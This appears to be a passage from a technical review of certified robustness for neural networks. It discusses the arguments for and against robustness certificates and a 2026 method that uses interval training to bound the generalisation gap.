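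The best case for certificates comes from an earlier paper, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). It treats robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for critical uses, because a network that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to withstand large ones. It also argues that certificates end the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defence. This is right within the certified region, where the proof also covers attacks not yet invented. The paper also suggests that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not fundamentally conflict. That claim has less support so far, since the best certified networks still label fewer unmodified images correctly than networks trained with PGD.

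Cullen and colleagues consider the argument that partial protection is better than none. They object that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other precautions, so that certificates become "security theater". This is a prediction about how users will behave, and the user studies they cite concern privacy guarantees. The risk is a good reason to state the region and the property next to every certificate, but it does little to justify omitting the proof.

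The objection matters much less for a controller with one fixed region. The requirement "the score must be at most 1,500" doesn't depend on a true label, and the region is based on the physical situation rather than a guess about an attacker.

### Extending a proof to unseen data

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use sound bounds to make a claim about data the network has never seen. They bound the generalisation gap, the average loss on new data minus the average loss on training data. The idea is that if replacing a few training examples could hardly change the network's losses, the network cannot depend much on the particular examples it saw.

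1. A method called Abstract Gradient Training repeats the training with intervals in place of single weights. The result is a box of weights that contains every network that training could have produced if up to k of the n examples had been different.
2. Interval bounds over this box limit how much the loss on an input could vary. Averaging over inputs, or taking the worst one, gives a number U for each k.
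3. B is the largest value of U·e^(−βk), so that replacing many examples counts for less. The number β sets how quickly the weight falls.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

expected gap ≤ B·exp(β·√(n·ln(1/δ)/2) + n·β²/8).

With the default β = 1/√n and with δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any training set size. If U comes from a separate validation set, the probability is slightly lower. The method needs only a fixed number of interval training runs, because a box computed for one k is also valid for every smaller k.

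The paper tests its method on small networks and on classification layers added to larger image and language models. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds, but they loosen as networks get deeper or train for longer, and can become too large to be useful. They apply to the average gap over possible training sets. The paper only sketches a looser bound for the gap of one particular trained network.

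The method bounds the ordinary loss at single inputs, so it does not prove that any unseen image has a safe region around it. In principle, it could instead bound a loss that measures the worst case over a region, but Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker do not try this. An engineer with 10,000 unused test images can already estimate, to within about a percentage point, what share of new regions can be verified.
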